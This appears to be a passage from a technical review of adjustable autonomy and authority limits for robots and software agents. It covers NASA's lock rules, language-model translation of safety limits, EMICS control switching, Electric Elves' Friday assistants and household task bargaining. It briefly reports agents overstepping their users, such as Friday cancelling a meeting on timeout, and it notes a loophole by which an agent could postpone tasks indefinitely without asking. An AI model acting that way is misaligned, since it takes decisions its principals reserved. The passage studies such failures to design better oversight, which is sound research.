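In PACT's terms, this is level 3 for one kind of action in one kind of situation. Its precision also creates a loophole. Myers and Morley's prototype has separate labels for abandoning a task, postponing it and transferring it to another agent, so an agent could postpone the manager's survey indefinitely without asking anyone unless the operator also included the label for postponing.

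The prototype, TIGER, used simulated trucks and helicopters to gather information after a simulated hurricane in Central America. A coordinator agent acted as the intermediary between the human supervisor and the agents that controlled the vehicles, and it assigned the tasks. Besides limits, supervisors could give TIGER preferences, such as responding to a medical emergency that affects more than ten people if its severity exceeds the importance of the current task. A preference is weaker than a KAoS obligation because it only ranks the available options, and the agent may be unable to follow it if every vehicle is busy.

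Rules for a group are harder to handle than rules for a single agent. Myers and Morley wanted supervisors to be able to require two trucks to stay within 15 miles of headquarters, but the prototype only handled guidance for individual agents. Each truck might leave because it expects the others to stay, so the trucks have to coordinate to follow such a rule. Later work on KAoS added collective obligations, which apply to a group of agents.

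A policy can also make an action depend on a set of conditions. COMPACT, a policy manager that underwent a trial in 2017, uses formal preconditions for entering new airspace. An equivalent rule for the inspection robot might be:

may enter the pump hall only if (no crew inside) ∧ (radio link working) ∧ (battery above 30%)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the robot must stay out if any condition is false. The designer also has to decide what happens when a condition is unknown, for instance because the sensor that counts people has failed. A precondition applies only when the robot enters. If a crew might walk into the hall while the robot is working, the plant needs another rule that applies for as long as the robot is inside.

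### Scopes and locks

NASA's water-recovery plant needed a different kind of limit because several engineers might want to work on it at once, and one could undo another's work or leave a pump drawing from a blocked source. The software granted permission for a scope, which was either the whole plant or one of its four units: the bioreactor, the reverse-osmosis unit, the air evaporator and the post-processor. A person who held a scope locked others out of it.

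Martin and colleagues give the rule in formal logic. Auth(a, x) means that agent a, who may be a person or the control software, has permission to act on component x. Sub(x, y) means that x is part of y. When agent b requests x, the software grants Auth(b, x) if and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. ∀a ¬Auth(a, x)
2. ∀a ∀y (Sub(x, y) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y))
3. ∀a ∀y (Sub(y, x) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y))

In words, nobody may hold the component itself, anything that contains it, or anything inside it.

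Suppose an engineer named Ana holds the reverse-osmosis unit. Ben asks for the bioreactor, and then Carla asks for the whole plant.

| Request | Is the component itself free? | Is everything that contains it free? | Is everything inside it free? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben: bioreactor | Yes | Yes, nobody holds the whole plant | Yes, the rule lists no smaller parts | Granted |
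| Carla: whole plant | Yes | Yes, nothing contains the plant | No, Ana and Ben each hold a unit | Refused |

Carla can have the plant once Ana and Ben have both finished. If Ben asks for the evaporator while Carla holds the plant, his request fails the second condition because the plant contains the evaporator.

Martin and colleagues give the rule in words and in symbols, and the two versions differ slightly, enough that software built from one would behave differently from software built from the other. The verbal version requires that no *other* agent hold an overlapping component, whereas the formula requires that no agent hold one, including the person asking. Suppose Ana alone holds the reverse-osmosis unit and wants to extend her permission to the whole plant. The verbal rule allows this, but under the formula she must first give up the unit, and someone else could take it before she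 makes her new request.

The rule also doesn't depend on how urgent a job is or how long anyone has waited. If other engineers keep taking single units, Carla might never get the plant. A routine job can hold up an urgent one, so NASA planned to let users override a refusal.

A lock determines who may act on something, but not what they may do to it. In the 2004 system, it also did not restrain the automation directly, because only people could request permissions. NASA's system instead limited the control software by reconfiguring it before each job. Martin and colleagues planned to let the software hold its own permissions, so that people would not unknowingly disturb it during a critical operation.

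A robot that requested locks in this way could follow the same rule as everyone else. The inspection robot would request a lock on the pump hall before driving in, and a maintenance crew's lock would keep it out just as it would keep out a second crew. The robot would also need to release its lock on each area as it left, or it would gradually lock everyone else out of the plant.

### Where the limits take effect

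NASA's locks depended largely on people's cooperation. Commands sent through the control software had some password protection, but anyone could walk up to a pump and switch it off. An engineer was supposed to wait after a refusal, but could still go ahead by hand. Martin and colleagues considered this acceptable because the users were highly trained and the locks were meant to coordinate them rather than keep intruders out. They hoped to strengthen enforcement later and pointed to earlier work by Suri, Bradshaw and others on enforcing policies in software.

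TRAC puts the check inside the agent's decision-making. When something happens, the agent's interpreter (the part of the program that chooses and runs plans) finds the plans that apply and ranks them. Before running the best one, it checks the permission requirements and, if one matches, asks the supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, it tries the next plan, until it finds one it may use or runs out. This stops a forbidden action before it starts, but only if programmers label the plans correctly. If a programmer forgets to put "abandon" on a plan that abandons a task, the agent will run that plan without asking.

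A check can also be placed outside the agent, between its decisions and the motors. A safety filter there does not depend on the planner having correct labels or even working properly. However, it only has access to movements. When a truck turns round, the filter can calculate whether the truck is about to enter a closed road, but not whether it is abandoning a survey or taking a detour.

Where to check a limit depends on what the limit refers to. An outside filter can check limits on position, speed and force, which is safer because a fault in the planner does not disable the filter. Limits that refer to the robot's goals or reasons have to be checked where the robot makes its decisions.

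### When the model leaves something out

These checks all rely on a model of what actions do, and that model may be incomplete. Martin and colleagues consider two jobs safe to run at the same time when the jobs need compatible plant settings and no action in one affects the same component or measured value as an action in the other. The pressure in a tube is one such measured value.

NASA could not apply this test because its models were not detailed enough. For the three jobs people did by hand, the software could prepare the plant but had no model of the job itself. It also recorded which valves were open and which pumps were running, but not the pressures a job required. The team found that jobs could interfere with each other even when their settings were compatible.

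The team compensated by locking more of the plant than necessary. If a job affected any part of a unit, the software locked the whole unit, and if it affected several units or the flow of water between them, the software locked the whole plant. For example, replacing the reverse-osmosis membranes puts the units on either side into standby, so the software would lock the whole plant. The extra locking caused no trouble for the few jobs the team considered, but it would probably slow work at a busier plant.

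Locking a whole unit guards against an effect missing from the model only if that effect stays inside the unit. Suppose Ben closes a valve by hand while cleaning the bioreactor, and the model doesn't show that this cuts off water to the reverse-osmosis unit. The software locks the bioreactor for Ben and leaves the reverse-osmosis unit with Ana. Ana's pump then runs dry, even though both permissions follow the rule.

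TRAC, Myers and Morley's software, has a similar weakness. It detects a conflict when one piece of guidance recommends a plan and another recommends against it, and resolves the conflict by giving one of them priority. It does not detect when two recommendations that appear compatible lead to a conflict later, such as two plans that each end up waiting for the other to finish.

A robot that moves around is harder to model than a water plant. Its designers would have to predict that parking in a corridor blocks a fire exit, or that lifting a hose moves whatever is attached to the other end. More detailed models allow smaller locks, but each extra detail can be wrong.

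### Limits in ordinary language

An operator who wants to keep a robot off a wet floor is unlikely to write that rule in formal logic. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to translate ordinary instructions into rules that software can check. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes two such systems. SafeGate draws on an international standard for personal-care robots to extract safety constraints from instructions, and blocks commands that violate those constraints. Safety Chip turns safety instructions into logical formulas and checks a language model's plans against them.

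*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a complete system linking an instruction to a robot's movements. The language model GPT-4o fills in a form with five fields: the type of limit, the object it concerns, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning speed. Software then finds the object in the robot's camera images and marks its position on a map. At every control step, a safety filter outside the planner simulates possible movements a short way ahead and works out how close each would come to breaking a limit. If the robot's intended command leaves too little margin, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

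The researchers gave GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so it never produced a wrong limit without warning. But even 60 independent attempts without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, and these attempts repeated only 12 instructions.

The simulated robot then tried five times to obey each of 22 limits. Its results work out to three violations in 110 runs, all involving instructions to slow down near something. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, however. The robot did worse at finishing its journeys. With vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", it never broke the limit but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. In the rest it ran out of time, either because it had marked too large an area as off limits or because the filter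 kept overriding its planner. In a cluttered office, a real robot using the system obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk.

The five-field form can hold a distance or a speed, but has no place for an order of events, such as "don't enter the pump hall until the crew has left". For that, researchers often use linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. ◇ means "at some point", □ means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". An instruction to read gauge 7 and never enter the pump hall becomes:

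◇ gauge_7 ∧ □ ¬pump_hall

Given a formula like this and a model of the robot, software can compute a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. The guarantee applies only to the formula, so the robot may still break the intended limits if they were translated incorrectly.

The best current models still get a noticeable share of translations wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the team's own small translator, which runs on the robot. The table gives the percentage of wrong translations, meaning those not logically equivalent to the intended formula.

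| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small onboard translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to a robot about numbered places and objects | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Sentences with nested conditions, in forms absent from the small translator's training | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

These instructions include goals as well as limits, so the figures are only a rough guide to errors in authority bounds. The figures also apply to written text, and a system that took spoken orders would add speech recognition errors.

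Much of the difference between the rows probably comes from how much each language can express. The mine rover has a fixed vocabulary of 36 basic facts, and its commands combine at most three requirements from 11 families. The nested sentences can put one condition inside another in many ways, and even the large models, which had no special training for either test, made about seven to nine times as many errors on them as on the rover's commands. A plant that can manage with a few standard kinds of limit should therefore prefer them to a language in which operators can write anything. The rover test may overstate the translators' accuracy, though, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and real miners might phrase commands less tidily.

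The small translator chooses from fixed options instead of writing free text. It either answers set questions, such as whether the instruction contains a place to avoid, or fills in a formula one level at a time, so it always produces a valid formula. For the rover's commands, it needs about 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its designers have to anticipate what people will want to express, because it cannot choose an answer that isn't on its list. For the numbered places and objects, the fixed questions covered 674 of the 678 intended formulas, so most of its errors there came from choosing the wrong answer.

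A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports tests in which the small open model Mistral-7B, with help from software that checked its output, wrote valid formulas 92.8% of the time but correct ones only 38.5% of the time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner given the wrong formula will faithfully carry out the wrong task. Even a correct formula can fail to protect people if its assumptions are false. For example, a rule to slow down whenever a pump is running is useless if the robot cannot tell that the pump is on.

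A mistake in a limit is also harder to notice than a mistake in a goal. The operator can see when the robot drives to the wrong gauge, but if the mediator has closed the wrong hall, nothing looks unusual until the robot enters the one that should have been closed. At Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the rover commands, an operator who set 20 limits in a shift would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong translation, assuming the errors were independent.

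Asking the operator what they meant makes translation much more accurate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that nl2spec, a translation system from 2023, produced correct translations 44.4% of the time without clarification from the user and 86.11% with it. However, this gives the operator another question to answer. Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without asking any, which suits a rover deep in a mine but leaves someone else to find the 4.6% of commands it gets wrong, which can include commands for blasting.

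## Who switches control, and on what signal

The right limits on a robot's autonomy can change within minutes. A robot driving itself safely down a corridor may need a person to take the joystick when its laser scanner starts to fail. An operator who is driving may also have to hand over control when an alarm goes off elsewhere. Somebody or something has to notice when control should change and make the switch.

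In software-initiated switching, unlike operator-initiated or mixed-initiative switching, the software alone decides when to switch control. This is useful in experiments because it isolates how well the software switches by itself.

Operators switch control for reasons that are hard to reproduce in software. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, list three from their earlier trials: operators return to the level of autonomy they prefer, they expect a problem, or they notice that the robot is already performing badly. An operator who sees noise starting to appear in the sensor display can take over before the robot's driving gets worse. But an operator absorbed in another task may not notice that the robot has stopped, and one who has lost the radio link cannot switch control at all. Software could make the switch in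 those cases if it had a reliable signal that one was needed.

### Measuring lost progress

Chiou and colleagues built a program to do this, the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS). It switches a wheeled robot between two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks on a destination and the robot drives there. EMICS looks for a shortfall in speed, which it calculates like this:

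1. A route planner, the "expert", runs in the background no matter who is driving. It has the destination, the robot's position and a fixed map of the building, but no information about obstacles missing from the map. It continually works out the forward speed s_E that would take the robot along the best route.
2. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed, s_R, to get the current error: e_t = s_E − s_R.
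3. It smooths the error, so that brief dips count for little: E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1).
4. If the smoothed error E_t is large, EMICS switches to the other level.

The expert is designed to plan for a building with nothing unexpected in it, so its speed is an upper limit on what the robot could reach.

The robot can only change speed by 0.1 metres per second at a time, so the error ranges from 0 to 0.1. A single bad reading of 0.1 raises the smoothed error by at most 0.006. If a robot that has been keeping up with the expert suddenly stops, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to pass 0.07, the threshold in the first version of EMICS.

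The researchers chose that threshold and the smoothing factor of 0.06 by replaying recordings of earlier trials in which only the operators could switch. They tried many combinations and kept the one whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for extra switches. The threshold therefore reflects how bad things had to get before the operators acted. It may also reflect some of their habits, since the recordings did not separate switches made out of preference from those made out of need.

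The first version switched far too often in a pilot test. The second uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. It sorts the error into small, medium and large, and the speed into reverse, zero and forward, and then applies three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, stay at the current level.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, stay, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of a tight spot.

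The output is still only "switch" or "don't switch". Going by the published category boundaries, the rules amount to a threshold of about 0.074 metres per second with an exemption for reversing, so the exemption is probably a bigger change than the fuzzy logic. After every switch, EMICS restarts the smoothed error and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

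The error shows that progress is poor but not why. EMICS assumes that the other party can do better and that the operator is willing to hand over control or take it back.

### Sixteen people and a simulated robot

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena of 11 by 13.5 metres and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser readings made the robot's own navigation worse. In another, the experimenter gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to decide whether the shapes were the same object rotated or mirror images. Operators were told to put the cards first. Each difficulty came up once in each direction.

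Each participant did one run with mixed-initiative switching and one with software-initiated switching, in varied order. When EMICS switched, it sounded an aircraft engine-failure alarm, announced the new level aloud and displayed a notice. Chiou and colleagues took the results for operator-initiated switching from an identical experiment that the same people had done seven months earlier. Workload is the score on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which higher numbers mean a more demanding task.

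| Average per run | Operator switches | Software switches | Both can switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving time (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time per set of cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Mistakes on the cards | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The differences in driving time were statistically significant. Both EMICS conditions also did significantly better than operator-initiated switching on card time and workload. The conditions did not differ reliably in collisions or card mistakes.

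Mixed-initiative runs were 44 seconds faster than operator-initiated ones, but some of that difference may come from practice. People did the operator-initiated runs first, so they already knew the arena and the puzzles when they started the other two kinds of run. EMICS also made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed-initiative runs, and none for four of the 16 people, so its switches probably didn't save that much time directly. EMICS may have helped indirectly by letting people concentrate on the cards, since most said informally that they trusted it to get the robot moving again. With EMICS running, they finished the cards about as fast as they did with no robot to look after (34 seconds).

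The comparison between the two EMICS conditions is sounder, because the researchers tested both in the same study and varied the order. Giving the operator a say in switching cut driving time by 18 seconds but slightly raised workload, a difference of borderline significance. Even in this comparison, the operators had the advantage of having practised switching in the earlier study.

People also switched much more than the task required. Runs needed about three switches when the software initiated them, compared with ten or more when operators could switch. Operators who switched often in the first study did so again seven months later, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two counts. Frequent switchers did not drive better. Personal style seems to explain much of the switching.

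### Conflict for control

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building in Birmingham, with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A stuffed meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, the operator had to mark the finds and the robot's path on a paper floor plan, as rescue teams often ask robot operators to do. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. This time every participant tried all three conditions, in varied order.

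| Average per run | Joypad only | Operator switches | Both can switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time on the floor plan (seconds) | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Mistakes on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operator-initiated switching was significantly faster than the joypad alone, and people found it less demanding. Driving time with mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. The advantage from the first experiment did not reappear, although with 12 people a modest real difference could easily have gone undetected.

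Chiou and colleagues blame what they call "conflict for control", in which the operator and the software keep undoing each other's switches. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others edged slowly past the box. In both cases the robot was no longer moving quickly toward its destination, so EMICS switched to autonomy, and the operator, not yet finished, switched back. Participants said that EMICS often switched sensibly but was sometimes intrusive and stopped them from driving freely.

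The counts fit this account. An average mixed-initiative run had 15.1 switches. EMICS made 3.4 of them and the operator made the other 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. Operators probably made the 2.6 extra switches to take back control. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have stepped in more for people who were already struggling.

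The pause after each switch did not prevent the conflict, because it lasts a couple of seconds and reading a sign takes longer. A longer pause would let the operator finish, but it would also leave a neglected robot idle for longer. A stationary robot produces the same error whether its operator is reading a sign or has turned away to draw on a floor plan, so no change to the threshold can distinguish the two cases, and the software needs information about the operator.

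It might also help to switch less drastically. EMICS takes over either all of the driving or none of it. Chiou and colleagues suggest adding a middle level for medium errors, in which the software would correct the operator's steering without replacing it. Their experiments cannot show whether operators objected to the timing of the switch or to how much control they lost. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), which studies AI help with problem solving rather than robots, varies the timing and amount of help separately because earlier research often conflated them.

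### Watching the operator

The next version of the switcher used a webcam. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, estimated from the video how far the operator's head had turned to the side, and treated an operator facing away from the screen as unavailable. If the operator was not attending to the screen, new rules overrode the old ones and kept the robot in autonomy or switched it to autonomy.

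The webcam version of EMICS corrected a fault in the original. When the robot's sensors became noisy during a puzzle, the original EMICS detected poor progress in autonomy and switched to teleoperation, even though the operator was not looking at the robot. Some operators found this frustrating.

Eight people tried both versions in simulation. With the webcam, they gave 8.5 correct puzzle answers instead of 7.6, rated their workload at 30.4 instead of 34.9, and had 5.5 control switches per run instead of 6.4. Driving time was almost the same, at 243.5 seconds with the webcam and 242 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment shows that a cheap camera can supply the signal, but it does not yet show that using the signal improves the work.

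Head direction is also only a rough guide to attention. The system would class an operator as unavailable for looking down at a floor plan to work out where the robot should go next, and as available for staring at the screen while thinking about something else. The camera would not have helped the people who drove up to the hazard signs either, because they were looking at the screen. The software had wrongly inferred where they wanted to go.

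*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) addresses both problems. Its switcher, HierEMICS, uses information about the operator's state and intent, and ranks its rules by how critical they are, so that a lower-ranked rule cannot override a higher-ranked one. In a simulated disaster with thirteen participants, HierEMICS led to fewer conflicts for control, fewer collisions and more efficient switching than EMICS. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would mean no reliable difference, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic (Z = −2.266) corresponds to about 0.023.

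The operator and the software can also negotiate before control switches. Chiou and colleagues proposed that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre should be able to refuse a handover, and that the software should be able to insist on one in a critical situation and explain why. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2022) develops this idea. Negotiation takes time, however, and works only if the operator answers.

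### When to stop waiting for an answer

Each researcher in the Electric Elves project had a software assistant called Friday, which decided, among other things, whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting. NASA's engineers compared these office assistants with their own liaison agents. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how Friday at first learned from examples when to ask its user and when to act alone. This caused trouble when users did not answer, because Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room.

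The team then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This led to new failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired. Another put off a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each delay followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan the whole sequence in advance, including who decides first, how long they have, and who decides next if no answer comes. They call this sequence a transfer-of-control strategy and write it as a string of letters. A means that the agent decides, H means that the human decides, and D means a change of plan that gains time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. For example, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide".

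The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the human is likely to answer, and what the delay costs. For a strategy that waits until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for having waited until t. The first part covers the cases in which the human answers in time. The second covers those in which the agent has to decide after the penalty for waiting has already been incurred.

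Suppose the inspection robot finds a hose across a corridor and has to decide whether to drive over it. A good decision matters more than a fast one, but the robot blocks the corridor while it waits. Let the operator's decision be worth 10 points and the robot's 6. The operator's chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long the robot has waited. An operator at the desk answers after 2 minutes on average, and a busy one after 20.

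| Situation | Robot decides at once (A) | Robot waits as long as it takes (H) | Robot waits 5 minutes, then decides (H(5)A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator at the desk; waiting costs 0.5 points a minute | 6.0 | **9.0** | 8.8 |
| Operator busy; waiting costs 0.5 points a minute | **6.0** | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Operator busy; waiting is free for 5 minutes, then costs 2 points a minute | 6.0 | −21.2 | **6.9** |

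In the second row, the busy operator would still make the better decision, by 4 points, but the average wait of 20 minutes loses 10 points, so the robot should not ask. The time limit helps only in the third row, perhaps because a maintenance crew will need the corridor in five minutes. The robot has a 22% chance of getting an answer by then and loses nothing by asking.

The first two rows illustrate a general result that Scerri and colleagues prove. The agent should take a decision back only if the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgment. If losses from delay grow steadily and the chance of an answer never changes, that comparison has the same result at every moment, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Time limits make sense when the losses accelerate. In practice they probably make sense more often, because a long silence suggests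 that the operator has gone away.

The robot might also back into an empty bay to give the operator more time to reply. This is a D action, and it is worthwhile if it prevents more loss during the wait than the move itself causes. It helps most when the operator is moderately likely to answer, because the move is unnecessary if the operator replies within seconds and useless if the operator never replies.

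Friday's users answered within about five minutes at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days if the question was whether to give a talk. No single strategy could suit all three, so the team had Friday calculate its strategy with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions step by step when their outcomes are uncertain. It takes account of who has control, whether they have answered and how much time is left, and recalculates the best action in each state. The agents ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of these decisions. Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and mistakes about one research group's meetings do little harm.

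Users still wanted to be able to override the calculation, so the team added constraints that let a user forbid an action or reserve certain decisions for themselves. These constraints are authority bounds in the sense used here, and the calculation could choose only among the strategies they left open. Fighter pilots' contracts with their computers similarly combined fixed levels and triggers. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (2026), Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib present a decision-theoretic framework inspired by those contracts and argue that the success of such a system depends on how, when and under what conditions the operator steps in.

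### Asking whoever is likely to be faster

For a team of construction robots at Carnegie Mellon University, the values in Scerri's formula came from a record of past attempts. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot used its arm to push the beams in. A remote operator could take over parts of the work, an approach called sliding autonomy.

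The software split most tasks into two small parts, an action and the monitoring of that action, and either could go to the operator. For example, the arm was good at inserting a beam, but the cameras were not precise enough to tell reliably whether it had gone in. So the robot could insert the beam while the operator judged from the video when it was in. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator aimed the cameras and the software watched for the marker, which it could recognise more easily than a person could.

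Before each attempt at a task, the software compared how long the job would take if the robot went next with how long it would take if the operator did. If the robot has already failed i times, its expected time is:

T_R(i) = p s + (1 − p) [f + T(i + 1)]

Here p is the robot's chance of success on this attempt, s is the time a successful attempt takes, and f is the time a failed one takes. T(i + 1) is the expected time to finish after one more failure, using the robot or the operator, whichever is then faster. The software makes the same calculation for the operator and picks whichever of them has the shorter expected time.

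Suppose a robot inserts a beam successfully 80% of the time, taking 60 seconds when it succeeds and 120 when it fails. The operator always succeeds and takes 100 seconds. If the robot tries first, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 100) = 92 seconds, so it should try. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 50%, trying again would take an average of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (120 + 100) = 140 more seconds, so it should ask for help. A fixed rule such as "try twice, then ask" would waste an average of 40 seconds after a first failure.

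The software kept separate records for each operator. For beginners, it fitted a learning curve and predicted the next point on it. After 15 to 20 attempts at a task, it assumed the operator had stopped improving and used their average. If the operator or the robot took much longer than usual, the software counted the attempt as a failure. This was the main way it regained control, since operators rarely gave it up voluntarily.

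Sellner and colleagues point out several flaws in this scheme. An operator who tried to return a task would usually get it back, because the software repeated its calculation and reached the same answer. An operator who took over just before the end of a task got credit for a very fast finish. The software also did not track how busy the operator was, so several robots could ask for help at once and have to wait. Scerri's formula includes the delay before a person answers, which would reduce this last problem, but it has no way of learning how good that person is. A mediator for several robots would need to account for both the delay and the person's skill.

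The experiment compared full autonomy, full teleoperation, system-initiative control and mixed-initiative control. In system-initiative runs, the operator could help only when the software requested it, and otherwise did another task with the screen off. In mixed-initiative runs, the operator watched throughout and could also step in without a request. Each of the 120 runs added one beam to the frame.

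| Way of working | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Full autonomy | 75% of runs succeeded, in about 7.3 minutes on average |
| Either form of sliding autonomy | Nearly as fast as full autonomy, with about half the workload of teleoperation |
| Full teleoperation | 96% of runs succeeded, but they took 1.5 to 2 times as long as with any form of autonomy |

The success rate generally rose with the operator's involvement. One operator did no better than full autonomy in the system-initiative runs, which makes sense if the software often failed to detect its own failures and so didn't request help. The same operator was slightly, but not significantly, slower with mixed initiative than with system initiative, perhaps from stepping in when the robots would have been faster. The other operator found it frustrating to be called away from the second task repeatedly. Skill made this worse, because the software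 sends more requests to a skilled operator.

The only two operators were both members of the project. The team had planned to use newcomers but found them three times slower than experts even after 14 hours of training. The two forms of sliding autonomy also differed in what the operator was doing, as well as in who could start a switch. The operator watched the robots under mixed initiative but worked on another task under the other form. The higher success rate with mixed initiative may therefore come as much from watching the robots as from being allowed to step in.

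### Bargaining over each step

Sellner's software assigned work to the operator on the assumption that the operator would do it. At home, a person may be on the phone or not feel like helping. MICoBot, a household robot system from 2025, lets the person and the robot negotiate in ordinary speech over who does each step of a job. In one trial, the robot asked a person to open a package with scissors. There were no scissors on the table, so the robot offered to fetch them but explained that it could not use them, and the person agreed to do the cutting.

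*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a system with three parts. A language model, GPT-4o, turns what the person has said, including any demands about who should do what, into short pieces of code. A planner runs that code and compares every way of dividing the remaining steps between the person and the robot. The third part carries out the robot's next action or puts its next request into words.

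The planner gives each step a cost. For the robot, this is the expected time to finish, with failed attempts counted as long ones. It comes from practice in simulation. For the person, the cost is:

α × (expected time) / p

The factor α is how much more a person's effort is worth than the robot's. The probability p is the chance that the person will agree to help, and a language model estimates it from the tone of the conversation. Suppose that opening a package takes a person 20 seconds and the robot 90, and that α is 3. If the person has been helpful and p is 0.9, asking them counts as 67 seconds once weighted by α and p, so the robot asks. If they have been grumpy and p is 0.3, asking counts as 200 seconds, so the robot opens the package itself.

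The planner has to meet all of the person's demands if some division of the work allows it. If a person insists that the robot do something it cannot do, the planner drops demands one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the work can continue. But the most recent demand may well be the one the person cares about most, especially if they have just changed their mind.

Eighteen people worked with MICoBot on three household tasks, for 27 hours in total. Its success rate was 60% better than when a language model made all the decisions, and at least 80% of participants preferred MICoBot. It also took 60% less human effort than having the person do everything. These results support MICoBot's way of dividing up the work, but measuring how much people gained from being able to start the bargaining themselves would require a comparison with a version in which only the robot could make proposals.

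Bargaining suits MICoBot's tasks because there is time to talk between steps. According to a later version of the paper, *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), the person and the robot must take turns, and the steps follow a fixed order. The system cannot handle a step that needs both at once, such as one holding a roll of tape while the other cuts it. In Birmingham, by contrast, the operators and the software could both control the same wheels while the robot was moving, and discussing who should steer past the box would have taken longer than the maneuver.

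## Whether the mediator may refuse or overrule the operator

Bargaining can end without agreement. For example, the operator might order the inspection robot to open a drain valve while the mediator's records show a maintenance crew working below it. The valve must either open or stay closed, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the operator or the mediator prevails.

In a lockout, the mediator refuses to let a person or the robot act on some part of the system. An override is an action that takes effect despite a lockout or another party's control. The operator can override the mediator by forcing open a valve that it has locked out, and the mediator can override the operator by taking over the robot while the operator is driving it towards crew members.

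The argument for giving a mediator these powers has four premises:

1. Operators make mistakes.
2. Some of those mistakes do harm that nobody can undo.
3. The mediator can detect such a mistake before it takes effect.
4. The mediator makes fewer mistakes than the operator.

### Harm that nobody can undo

*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) cites a finding that human error caused half of the terminal failures of disaster robots. That figure does not show how many of those failures software could have prevented, and it leaves out the times when an operator rescued a robot from its own mistake.

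Preventing irreversible harm is a good reason to block a command, but the block itself can cause such harm. NASA's locks on the water-recovery plant carried this risk. Martin and colleagues worried that enforcing a refusal could stop someone from taking necessary action in an emergency, which would be especially serious in a life-support system.

An engineer whose request the mediator refused could still do the work by hand, or ask the colleague who held the permission to give it up. The team was planning an override and working on rules for notifying the other people affected. The notice would need to arrive before the override took effect, since a colleague might have a pump open at the time.

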